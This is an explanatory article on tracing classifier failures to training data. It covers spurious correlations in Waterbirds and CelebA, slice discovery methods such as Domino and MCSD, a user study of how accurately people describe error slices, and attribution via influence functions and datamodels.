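# Tracing Model Failures to Groups of Training Data

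## What it means to trace a failure to a group of training data

Training-data debugging means finding the training examples that cause a machine-learning model's errors, then changing the data and retraining. Much of the work concerns classifiers, which assign each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier's errors are often concentrated in one kind of input. A program that tells waterbirds from landbirds with 97% accuracy may still misclassify two in five ducks standing on land, and a program that detects blond hair may miss most blond men. Failures like these often come from the training data, and usually many examples contribute to them. It is hard to find those examples without retraining the model to test each candidate, and to predict the effect of removing them.

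### Average loss and the worst group

Training starts from $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss function $\ell$, a number that grows as the model's prediction for an example gets worse. Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

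The average loss weights every example equally, so a rare kind of example adds little to it. The loss also does not distinguish features that define a class from features that merely accompany it in the sample. When an attribute correlates with the label in the training data but not in the task itself, the correlation is spurious, and a model can lower its average loss by using that correlation.

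Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A rule based only on the background would be right on 95% of the training images.

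They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, starting from weights learned in earlier training. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set and 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. The average stays high because it weights each combination by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training images, so a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by about half a percentage point. The test set has as many waterbirds on land as on water, so there are enough images of the rare cases to measure accuracy on them reliably.

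The same network had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so checking its training errors would not have revealed the fault. It fitted the rare images without learning a rule from them that worked on new ones.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, analyse a simplified case that shows why average loss leads here. Represent each image by a vector of features, and let the vectors for each combination of class and background scatter around their own mean in a normal distribution, with the same covariance $\Sigma$ everywhere. Write $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ for the difference between the two classes on the same background, and $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ for the difference between the two backgrounds within the same class. Now take the extreme case in which the training data contain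 only the two common combinations. Bird and background always change together, and the linear classifier with the lowest average loss has weights

$$\beta \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\Delta_{\text{core}} + \Delta_{\text{spur}})$$

The classifier uses both differences because the training data provide no way to separate them. Let $c$ and $s$ measure how strongly $\beta$ points along $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution. The error rate is then $\Phi(-\tfrac12(c+s))$ on the common combinations and $\Phi(\tfrac12(s-c))$ on the missing ones. Reliance on the background lowers the error where the correlation holds and raises it where the correlation breaks. If $s$ exceeds $c$, the classifier does worse than chance on the missing combinations. This is a limiting case, since real datasets such as Waterbirds contain at least a few examples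 of the rare combinations.

Waterbirds is artificial, but CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, produces the same pattern in ordinary photographs. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on 162,770 of them to recognise blond hair, with 1,387 blond men in the set, and got 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% on the worst combination of hair colour and gender. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, call this task CelebA-Blond and add a second one, CelebA-Age, in which the classifier separates young faces from old ones. Young women and old men outnumber old women and young men there, and Jain and colleagues sampled the data so that the ratio is 4:1. They trained plain classifiers on all three datasets:

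| Dataset | Label | Side attribute | Skew in the training data | Worst-group accuracy, plain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 95% of each class on its usual background | 57.9% |
| CelebA-Blond | blond or not | gender | 94% of blond images show women | 45.9% |
| CelebA-Age | young or old | gender | 40,000 majority images, 10,000 minority images | 56.7% |

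The size of the minority poorly predicts how bad the failure will be. CelebA-Age has 10,000 images that go against the correlation and Waterbirds has a few hundred, but worst-group accuracy is almost the same on both.

### Error slices, attribute groups and training groups

The literature uses the word "group" for several different sets, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about causes.

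An *attribute group* contains all examples with a given class label and a given side attribute, such as "waterbird, land background". Waterbirds has four. The same definition picks out examples in the training set and in the test set. Worst-group accuracy, the usual yardstick, is the accuracy on the attribute group where the model does worst:

$$\text{WGA}(\theta) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \Pr\left[f_\theta(x) = y \mid (x,y) \text{ in group } g\right]$$

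Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of attribute groups and $f_\theta(x)$ is the class that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to $x$.

An *error slice* is a set of evaluation examples that share some property and on which the model does worse than average. The slice may match an attribute group, such as waterbirds on land, or the shared property may be one that nobody has annotated. For example, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has pictures of a fish called the tench with and without a person in the frame, but it does not label which are which.

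A *training group* is a set of training examples considered together as a possible cause of a model's behaviour. Almost any rule can define one. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) grouped examples by shared feature values, by cluster, by the automatic rule that labelled them, and by the crowdworker who wrote them.

The training group responsible for an error slice does not have to look like the slice. When a model misclassifies waterbirds on land, it most plausibly learned the background shortcut from images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land work against the shortcut, so deleting them would most likely make the failure worse.

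### Resemblance, scores and effects

To say that a training group caused a failure is to say something about a model that does not exist yet, the one that the same training procedure would produce without the group. Let $D$ be the training set, $S$ the training group, and $F$ any quantity computed from a trained model, for instance its average loss on the error slice. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, define the leave-group-out effect as

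$$\mathcal{I}(S) = F(\hat\theta_{D \setminus S}) - F(\hat\theta_D)$$

where $\hat\theta_{D \setminus S}$ are the parameters after training on everything except $S$. If $F$ is the loss on the slice, a negative value means that removal helped. If $F$ is worst-group accuracy, a positive value does. Leave-group-out retraining is the direct way to measure the effect: delete $S$, train again, compare.

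People often make one of two weaker claims instead. One is that the training examples *resemble* the errors. A debugger can check this quickly by comparing feature vectors, but resemblance doesn't show whether an example helped or hurt. A misclassified waterbird on land resembles both the training landbirds on land, which share its background and probably did the harm, and the 56 training waterbirds on land, which probably helped. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) studied which group of training images, such as an artistic style, contributed most to an image generator's output, using models retrained without each group as the reference. Average similarity to a group's images could be competitive with other methods at ranking the groups but was typically weaker at identifying the top one. The study used generators, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers, because a group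 can be similar to an output without contributing much to it.

The other stand-in is a high *attribution score*, which estimates how much one training example raises or lowers the model's performance on one evaluation example. Most methods compute it from gradients or a fitted approximation, without retraining for each removal. Attribution scores are far more useful than resemblance because their sign distinguishes examples that help from those that hurt, but they are still predictions. The standard way to score a training group is to add up its members' scores, but Heo and colleagues point out that this additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of the true retraining effect.

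Only the claim that *removing the examples changes the errors* is about cause, and whether it holds depends on the training recipe and the rest of the data. Sagawa and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50, so retraining it without some Waterbirds images measures only the effect of those images in the later training. Murata and colleagues attach a similar condition to their large generators, which they retrain from a fixed pretrained starting point. The rest of the data matters because removing a group may change the errors a lot in one dataset but little in another that contains a near copy of the group.

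### Why single examples are often the wrong unit

Leave-one-out retraining, which removes one example at a time, gives a misleading answer when many similar examples cause a failure together. Koh and colleagues describe the problem with a cluster of similar points, where removing any one of them may barely change the model even though removing all of them changes it a lot.

Removing a group of examples can have a much larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Suppose we fit a single number $\theta$ to $m$ identical examples with input 1 and target 1, using squared loss and a penalty of strength 1 that pulls $\theta$ towards zero. The solution is $\theta = m/(m+1)$. With 100 copies, $\theta$ is 0.9901. Removing one copy gives 0.9900, a change of about 0.0001, while removing all 100 gives 0, a change of 0.99. The 100 single removals add up to 0.0099, a hundredth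 of the joint effect. Each single effect is exactly what retraining would give, so the gap does not come from approximation error.

Removing a single example has a large effect if it has no near-copies, and almost none if it has many. With one copy, $\theta$ is 0.5, and removing that copy takes it to 0. In Waterbirds, the largest attribute group, landbirds on land, has 3,498 images. Removing one leaves 3,497 with the same link between background and label, so ranking images by their individual effects is likely to favour unusual images over the many ordinary ones that produced the shortcut.

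Experiments on near-duplicates are consistent with this. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found that when an image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, had near-duplicates, several training images had a similar amount of influence on it. For text, it found that records with near-duplicates were easier to extract from the trained model than unique ones, even though each had less influence on itself.

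The effect of a single example is also hard to measure. Training involves chance, in the initial weights and in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give two different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) retrained a small network on a table of concrete measurements, leaving out different single examples. The outputs varied so much between runs, and so little between removed examples, that predicted and measured effects had a correlation near zero. The differences were real, but they appeared only in averages over a very large number of runs. *LoRIF* (2026) repeated everything with 50 random seeds, so it needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of 50 single examples from a set of 1,024 text sequences.

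Even without repeats, measuring leave-one-out effects for a whole training set of $n$ examples requires training $n+1$ models, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. For Waterbirds, that is 4,796 training runs, whereas leaving out each of its four attribute groups in turn takes five.

However, a training set of $n$ examples has $2^n$ subsets, too many to retrain without each one, so researchers have to propose a group before they can test it by retraining. Attribution scores for single examples remain useful for choosing which groups to test.

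### The order of work and the labels it needs

A full investigation has five steps. Suppose a bird classifier disappoints in use.

1. Find the slice. Examine the errors on held-out data until a shared property emerges, such as "waterbird, land background".
2. Score the data. Estimate for each training example whether it raises or lowers performance on the slice.
3. Choose what to remove. Turn the scores into a training group, perhaps all examples below a threshold, perhaps a describable set such as one photographer's pictures.
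4. Predict the effect of removing that group, before touching the data.
5. Retrain without the group and compare the result with the prediction, on the slice and on everything else.

Published methods often merge some of these steps. D3M, the method of Jain and colleagues, gives each training example a single score for its effect on the attribute groups, with more weight on groups where the loss is high. By default, it then removes every example with a negative score and retrains. The sign of the score serves as the prediction of whether removing an example will help. That is enough for a repair, but D3M doesn't predict how much accuracy will improve, so retraining can test only the direction of the change.

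How much of this a debugger can do depends on whether the side attribute has been labelled, and on which data. Jain and colleagues separate three settings. With *full information*, every training and validation example is labelled with its attribute group. The debugger can then use the most direct remedies, such as discarding images until all attribute groups are equally large, or the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which minimises the loss of the worst attribute group instead of the average. This setting is also the most expensive, because the whole training set must be annotated. Balancing CelebA-Age would also discard 30,000 of its 50,000 images.

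With *partial information*, only the validation set has group labels. The debugger knows which kinds of input fail and has to work out which training examples are responsible. Attribution methods suit this situation well, though Waterbirds makes them look a little better than they are. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced its validation set, which therefore contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. A validation set split off at random would have far fewer, and its estimates for the rare group would be much noisier.

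In the *no information* setting, neither set has group labels. Jain and colleagues observe that the problem then has no solution in theory, because if a classifier makes at least one mistake, a group containing only its mistakes gives it a worst-group accuracy of zero. The setting is still workable in practice because the groups people care about are coherent, like photographs with a land background, and coherent groups leave traces that an algorithm can look for.

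Group labels can also enter through model selection, where they are easier to overlook. Park and colleagues use worst-group accuracy to choose the settings and final checkpoint for every method they compare, including plain training. For plain training, they report 69.1% on Waterbirds, a figure taken from an earlier benchmark, and 62.6% on CelebA hair colour. Jain and colleagues report 57.9% and 45.9% on the same two tasks. Selection probably explains part of the difference. A removal method that reached 70% on Waterbirds would improve on Jain and colleagues' baseline by twelve points, but on Park and colleagues' by less than one.

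## Finding the test examples on which the model fails together

When the evaluation data have group labels, worst-group accuracy points to the error slice. Without labels, the slice can be hard to find. For example, classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays have learned to rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, so they often fail on patients who do not have one yet. If the hospital's records do not state which X-rays show a drain, the person debugging the model has to work out what the errors have in common. Slice discovery methods are algorithms for doing this.

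### The problem stated formally

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give the definition that most later work follows. Each example has an input $X$, a label $Y$ and membership in some hidden slices, with $S^{(j)}=1$ if it belongs to slice $j$. Each slice corresponds to a concept that an expert in the field would recognise. For accuracy as the measure, the classifier $f_\theta$ underperforms on slice $j$ if

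$$\Pr[f_\theta(X)=Y \mid S^{(j)}=1] < \Pr[f_\theta(X)=Y \mid S^{(j)}=0] - \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the smallest gap that matters for the application. A slice discovery method receives the classifier and a labelled dataset. It returns a handful of slicing functions $\psi$, each of which marks every example as in or out. The method succeeds if, for every hidden slice $u$, one of its functions $v$ satisfies

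$$\Pr[S^{(u)}=1 \mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1] > \beta$$

for some threshold $\beta$. This is a condition on precision alone. A function that returns twenty members of a slice of a thousand can pass it, even if those twenty are the ones the model finds hardest.

The slice must have a high error rate and be coherent. Either property is easy to get alone, since the set of all errors has an error rate of 100% and ordinary clustering finds groups of similar images. The methods differ mainly in how they combine the two.

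They also work on held-out data, which the model did not see in training. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, explain that deep networks fit their training data so closely that the remaining training errors carry little information about failures on new inputs. The Waterbirds network, with no training errors, is an extreme case. The drawback is that the held-out set must contain enough examples of the slice for a pattern to show.

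### How Domino finds and names a slice

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three steps.

The first is to *embed* the held-out examples, which means turning each into a vector $z_i$ so that similar examples lie close together. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place an image near the text that describes it. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar models for chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, using the doctors' reports that came with them as the text.

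The second step is to *slice*. Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of $\bar k$ components. Each component has a normal distribution over the embeddings, a distribution $p$ over the true labels and a distribution $\hat p$ over the classifier's predictions $\hat y_i$. Within a component, the model treats all three as independent. The fitting procedure maximises

$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j=1}^{\bar k}P(S^{(j)}=1)\,P(z_i\mid S^{(j)}=1)\,P(y_i\mid S^{(j)}=1)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S^{(j)}=1)^{\gamma}$$

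The fitting algorithm alternates between assigning examples to the components that explain them best and refitting the components to their examples. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much weight labels and predictions get relative to the embeddings. At $\gamma=0$, the method clusters the embeddings without using labels or predictions. Eyuboglu and colleagues use $\gamma=10$, so a label that is twice as likely under one component as under another favors the first by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. They advise users to lower $\gamma$ when the slices look incoherent and to raise it when they contain too few errors.

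Domino fits 25 components and keeps those where the class proportions of the labels and predictions differ most, measured by $\sum_c|\hat p_c-p_c|$ over the classes $c$. Suppose 90% of the examples in one component are waterbirds, but the classifier predicts "waterbird" for only 20% of them. The score is $0.7+0.7=1.4$, out of a maximum of 2. A component with equally many errors in each direction would score zero. Domino makes such components less likely by starting each one from a single cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts examples by true label and prediction. One cell, for example, contains the waterbirds that the classifier took for landbirds.

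The third step is to *describe* the slice. Domino averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. In a slice of misclassified waterbirds, the subtraction removes most of what represents "waterbird" and leaves what is unusual about these images. CLIP embeds text in the same space as images, so Domino can compare the result with thousands of candidate phrases and return the closest. It can't return a concept missing from the list. For portraits, Eyuboglu and colleagues generated 10,000 phrases by having a language model fill in templates. For ImageNet, they used the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia.

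### Other ways to combine error and coherence

GEORGE, the method from *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), is older and simpler. It reduces the embeddings to a few dimensions and clusters them within each class. The clusters stand in for the missing group labels, both for measuring worst-group accuracy and for training the model to do better on its worst group. On four datasets, including Waterbirds, the clusters matched subclasses on which the model did poorly.

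*The Spotlight* (2021) searches the embedding space directly for a region of high loss. It places a round, bell-shaped weighting over the space and moves it to where the weighted average loss is highest. A setting fixes the region's minimum size, typically 2% of the data, so that it can't shrink to a few bad errors. Because the method uses only the loss, it can put false positives and false negatives in the same slice, making it harder to interpret.

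PlaneSpot compresses the classifier's internal representation of each image, appends the classifier's confidence, and clusters the results. It ranks clusters by error rate times number of errors, which favours large clusters with high error rates.

None of these methods measures coherence as such. They rely on clustering or on a compact region to produce it. Yu and colleagues propose a direct measure, *manifold compactness*. They link each example to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the CLIP embedding, with $q_{ij}=1$ if example $j$ is among the neighbours of example $i$ and 0 otherwise. The compactness of a slice $\hat S$ is

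$$MC(\hat S)=\frac{1}{|\hat S|}\sum_{i,j\in\hat S}q_{ij}$$

Compactness is the average number of a slice member's nearest neighbours that also belong to the slice. The idea is that distances between neighbours are informative even where long-range distances in a high-dimensional space are not. In CelebA, for example, the embeddings of blond men have a larger variance than those of all blond people (39.6 against 36.2), although blond men are the more specific group. Compactness rose every time Yu and colleagues moved from a broader group to a narrower one.

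Their algorithm, MCSD, gives each example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises loss and compactness together:

$$\max_w\;\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the classifier's loss on example $i$, $n$ is the number of held-out examples, $\alpha$ is the largest share of them that the slice can contain, and $\lambda$ sets how much coherence counts. The examples with the largest weights form the slice. To find a second slice, the user removes the first from the data and runs the algorithm again.

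Yu and colleagues tested the algorithm, without giving it gender labels, on a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA. The network was right on 76.4% of all blond people but on only 33.8% of those in the slice the algorithm found. All the images they sampled from this slice showed men, so the algorithm had recovered the network's known failure on blond men. The network's accuracy was similar, 34.6%, on the slice found by Domino, but only a little over half of the people in that slice were men.

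### What the benchmarks measure

CelebA is a convenient test because everybody already knows the answer. To test methods on a larger scale, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted the answers themselves. They trained 1,235 classifiers, 984 of them on natural images, 221 on chest X-rays and 30 on brain recordings, and gave each a dataset with one of three defects:

- In a *rare* slice, a subclass makes up only 1% to 10% of its class.
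- In a *correlation* slice, another attribute correlates with the label at a strength between 0.2 and 0.8, and the slice contains the examples that go against the correlation.
- In a *noisy label* slice, between 1% and 30% of a subclass has wrong labels.

They kept a classifier only if its accuracy on the planted slice was at least ten percentage points lower than elsewhere. The public version of the benchmark, dcbench, has 886 of these settings, all with images.

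The main score is *precision-at-10*. Each method ranks the examples in a slice by how strongly they belong to it, and the score is the share of the top ten that come from the planted slice. If a method returns several slices, the score uses the best match. Like the formal definition, the score doesn't measure how much of the planted slice the method missed.

In 2022, Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the 1,235 settings, and earlier methods found it in at most 23%. For natural images, Domino's first choice of phrase was the name of the slice or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of defect. Yu and colleagues later ran four methods on the public settings and got these values of precision-at-10:

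| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, as expected for an algorithm that maximises it. The precision figures are better evidence because they use labels that the algorithm did not optimise for. But on correlation slices, the type that includes Waterbirds, fewer than five of MCSD's top ten examples came from the planted slice on average.

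These scores probably understate somewhat how well the methods work. A real classifier can have coherent weaknesses besides the planted one, and a method gets no credit for finding those. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted slice were random, and the methods often scored higher on them.

On correlation slices in natural images, a very simple baseline beat Domino's mixture model. The baseline returns the cells of the confusion matrix, such as all waterbirds that the model classified as landbirds. This result makes sense when the shortcut is strong, because most misclassified waterbirds are then on land, so the errors are nearly the same as the slice. On rare and noisy label slices, Domino's mixture model had about twice the precision of the next-best method, GEORGE.

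On natural images, general-purpose embeddings such as CLIP beat the classifier's own internal representation by nearly 15 points in precision-at-10. The gap was much smaller on correlation slices, presumably because a classifier that uses the background has to represent it.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion from a slice

These benchmarks test whether a slice matches an answer that the researchers planted. In practice, a person looks at the slice, decides what its images have in common and acts on that description. For example, if someone concludes that a detector misses stop signs in snow, the company may spend a winter collecting photographs of snowy roads.

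In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how often such descriptions are true. They trained a network to detect objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and planted no errors in it. For each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they produced four slices with Domino, four with PlaneSpot and four by drawing misclassified images at random, for a total of 60. The random draws imitate a developer who just scrolls through the errors. The same four researchers had created PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to favour Domino.

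The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each slice. For each slice, they looked at the top 20 images, with the errors marked, and wrote one description of the group on which they thought the model did badly, which gave 180 hypotheses in total. They also ticked the images that fitted their description and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

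Johnson and colleagues then tested the hypotheses on new images. They used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by similarity to the description, went through the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that matched it. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the same object, also retrieved with CLIP. They dropped 44 hypotheses for which they couldn't find at least 15 matching images.

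Of the remaining 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. So about a quarter of the descriptions people wrote from Domino's slices, and half of those from PlaneSpot's, named a group on which the model did not do much worse.

These percentages depend on how one collects the test images. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical pictures first, and the model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 top-ranked photographs but in only 58% of all photographs of broccoli. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the test in two other ways. In one, they compared the images that fit the description with all photographs of the object. In the other, they also changed the retrieval to favour images that matched the description better than they matched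 the object's name alone.

| Source of the slice | Main test | Compared with all photographs | Changed retrieval as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The methods rank in the same order each time, which is good evidence that Domino helps. But the share of correct hypotheses varies from 37% to 68%, so the study gives only a rough estimate of how often a description is correct.

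People found slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and marked about 13 of the 20 images as fitting their description, against about 9 for random errors. But this coherence was a poor guide to whether their hypothesis was correct. The number of fitting images had a rank correlation of 0.06 with correctness, and 60% of hypotheses with at least 15 fitting images were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods.

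Johnson and colleagues suspect that this follows from how the methods work. If a model misses 200 of 1,000 photographs of giraffes behind a fence, the same 20% that it misses among giraffes in general, a method that looks for errors will still mostly return images from the 200. A viewer who sees twenty photographs, each with a fence, and a very low accuracy will naturally blame the fence. The slice is coherent and full of errors, but it is a biased sample of the photographs of giraffes behind a fence. MCSD has the same weakness in principle because it also selects high-loss examples, and its designers deliberately rank coherence above error when comparing methods.

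The viewers also disagreed with each other. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices from the two methods, and for 30% they wrote three different ones. Everybody described one slice as broccoli on pizza, but for many others the "shared property" depended on the viewer.

This was a small study of one model, with students and familiar objects. A radiologist looking at X-rays might do better, or at least differently. I still expect the bias towards errors to remain, because it comes from the slices rather than the participants.

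### Collecting every example that fits a description

The remedy is to measure the model on all the data that match the description, including the examples it gets right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemSlicer, a tool that uses language models to do this for text. The paper presents SemSlicer as a complement to slice discovery, which supplies hypotheses that SemSlicer can test.

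Suppose a developer suspects that a toxicity classifier too often flags harmless comments about Muslims. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. SemSlicer turns a description such as "comments about Muslims" into a yes-or-no question, optionally adds a few examples that a stronger model has labelled, and has a cheaper model answer the question for every text in the dataset. The texts that get a "yes" form the slice, whether or not the classifier got them right.

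Yang and colleagues tested it on 26 slices with known members from four text datasets. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100% for a perfect match. The best fully automatic setup averaged 71.6%, and having a person help with the wording raised this to 75.9%. The automatic setup cost about $1.70 per slice for 6,000 comments, against an estimated $432 for human annotators. These figures are from 2024, with GPT-4 as the stronger model and Flan-T5 as the cheaper one.

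That accuracy was enough in most cases. The classifiers did significantly worse than average on 7 of the 26 slices, and SemSlicer's slices revealed all seven, with one false alarm. The false alarm involved test comments about gay people. The classifier's true accuracy on these was 70.6%, close to its average of 69.4%, but its accuracy on the comments that SemSlicer collected was 63.8%. Imperfect slices can therefore still be misleading, though much less often than sets of images chosen for their errors.

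Yu and colleagues ran MCSD on a toxicity classifier built from BERT, an older language model, and found a slice of toxic comments on which the classifier's accuracy was 25.2%, compared with 61.2% on all toxic comments. They gave ChatGPT ten comments from the slice and ten from the whole category and asked for the main difference. From its answer and their own reading, they concluded that the classifier tends to miss toxicity in comments that speak favourably of minority groups. This is plausible, but the algorithm picked the slice for its high loss, so confirming the conclusion would require measuring accuracy on all toxic comments that speak favourably of minority groups.

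### What a slice leaves open

A search that finds no systematic errors is weak evidence that the model has none. *The Spotlight* states that its method can show that such an error exists but can't prove that there are none. Eyuboglu and colleagues worry that Domino could give a false sense of security, and they recommend using it alongside ordinary evaluation on accurately labelled, representative test sets.

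Confirming a slice also does little to explain why the model fails on it. Domino, Spotlight, PlaneSpot and MCSD do not examine the training data. GEORGE uses its clusters in training to improve performance on the groups that do badly, but it does not identify which training examples harmed them. InfEmbed and Auto-D3M, by contrast, group errors by the training examples that contributed to them.

The three defects in dcbench can produce held-out errors that look the same, but each needs a different repair. Suppose a slice consists of blond men whom the classifier calls "not blond", and a check on all blond men confirms the failure. The training set may contain too few blond men, so the remedy is more data and there is nothing to delete. It may contain so many blond women that the classifier learned to use gender, so the examples to remove or down-weight are mostly photographs of women, none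 of which are in the slice. Or annotators may have labelled many blond men as "not blond", so those mislabelled photographs are the ones to remove.

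## Scoring training examples by their effect on a failing slice

Suppose a check on held-out data confirms that a bird classifier does badly on waterbirds photographed on land. The debugger now needs to estimate how much each training image raises or lowers performance on that slice. Retraining without each image in turn is too slow and too noisy. Influence functions, datamodels and TRAK estimate each training image's effect on one test image at a time. D3M combines TRAK's scores across test images into a single score for each training image.

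A convenient measure of performance on a test example $z$ is the *margin*,

$$f(z;\theta)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. With two classes, the margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The attribution score of training example $z_i$ for $z$ estimates

$$\tau(z)_i\approx f(z;\hat\theta_D)-f(z;\hat\theta_{D\setminus z_i})$$

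The score is the margin with the example minus the margin without it, so a positive score means the example helps. The order of subtraction is the reverse of that in the leave-group-out effect.

### The influence function

Instead of deleting a training example, we can ask what happens if its weight in the training loss changes slightly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this idea from robust statistics to modern machine learning. Add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to example $z_i$:

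$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\ell(z_j;\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes the example. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta),\qquad H=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\nabla^2\ell(z_j;\hat\theta)$$

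The matrix $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss. By the chain rule, the estimated score is

$$\tau(z)_i=-\frac1n\,\nabla f(z;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

The rightmost factor, the gradient $\nabla\ell(z_i)$, gives the strength and direction of the training example's pull on the parameters. It is close to zero for an example the model classifies with near certainty. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a movement of the parameters. Where many examples constrain the parameters, the curvature is high and one example moves them little. The gradient $\nabla f(z)$ then converts the movement into a change in the margin on the test example.

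In the earlier example of fitting one number $\theta$ to $m$ identical points, the formula predicts that removing one point changes $\theta$ by $1/(m+1)^2$, and the true change is $1/(m(m+1))$. These are close when $m$ is large. With 100 copies, the prediction is 0.000098 and the true change is 0.000099. With a single copy, the prediction is 0.25 and the true change is 0.5, because the formula uses the curvature from before the removal, and half of that curvature came from the point itself.

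A neural network with ten million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{14}$ entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang's implementation avoids storing it by computing only Hessian-vector products. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, which is generally not true of deep networks. Koh and Liang found that the approximations can still be informative for such networks, but later comparisons, including the TRAK results below, were less favourable.

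When debugging an error, the choice of output determines whether the examples that support it get positive or negative scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) measures the loss on the label that the model *predicted*. A positive score then means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, so if the prediction is wrong, positive scores mark the examples that support the error. If the output is the margin of the correct class, those examples get negative scores. The same work also rescales the scores to have mean zero over the training set, which preserves their ranking but moves the zero point. A rule such as "remove everything below zero" would then remove examples that are merely less helpful than average.

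### Datamodels

A datamodel replaces the calculus with a large experiment. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, train a network from scratch on each, and record its margin on the test example $z$. They then fit a linear function that predicts the margin from a list of which training examples were present:

$$\tau(z)=\arg\min_{w}\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\big(w^\top\mathbf 1_{S_j}-f(z;\hat\theta_{S_j})\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

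The vector $\mathbf 1_{S_j}$ has a 1 for every training example in $S_j$ and a 0 elsewhere. The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, sets most coefficients to zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on relatively few training examples. The coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution score, which estimates how much the margin on $z$ changes when example $i$ is added to a random subset.

A simpler estimate of the same quantity is the difference between two averages. If the margin on a waterbird on land averages 0.4 over the networks trained with a certain landbird photograph and 0.5 over those trained without it, the photograph's score is −0.1. The regression estimates the scores of all training examples at once.

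Random subsets also reduce the problem of near-copies. If a photograph has two near-copies, a random half of the data lacks both about a quarter of the time, and the photograph's effect becomes visible in those runs. Random subsets help much less with a shortcut that thousands of ordinary images support.

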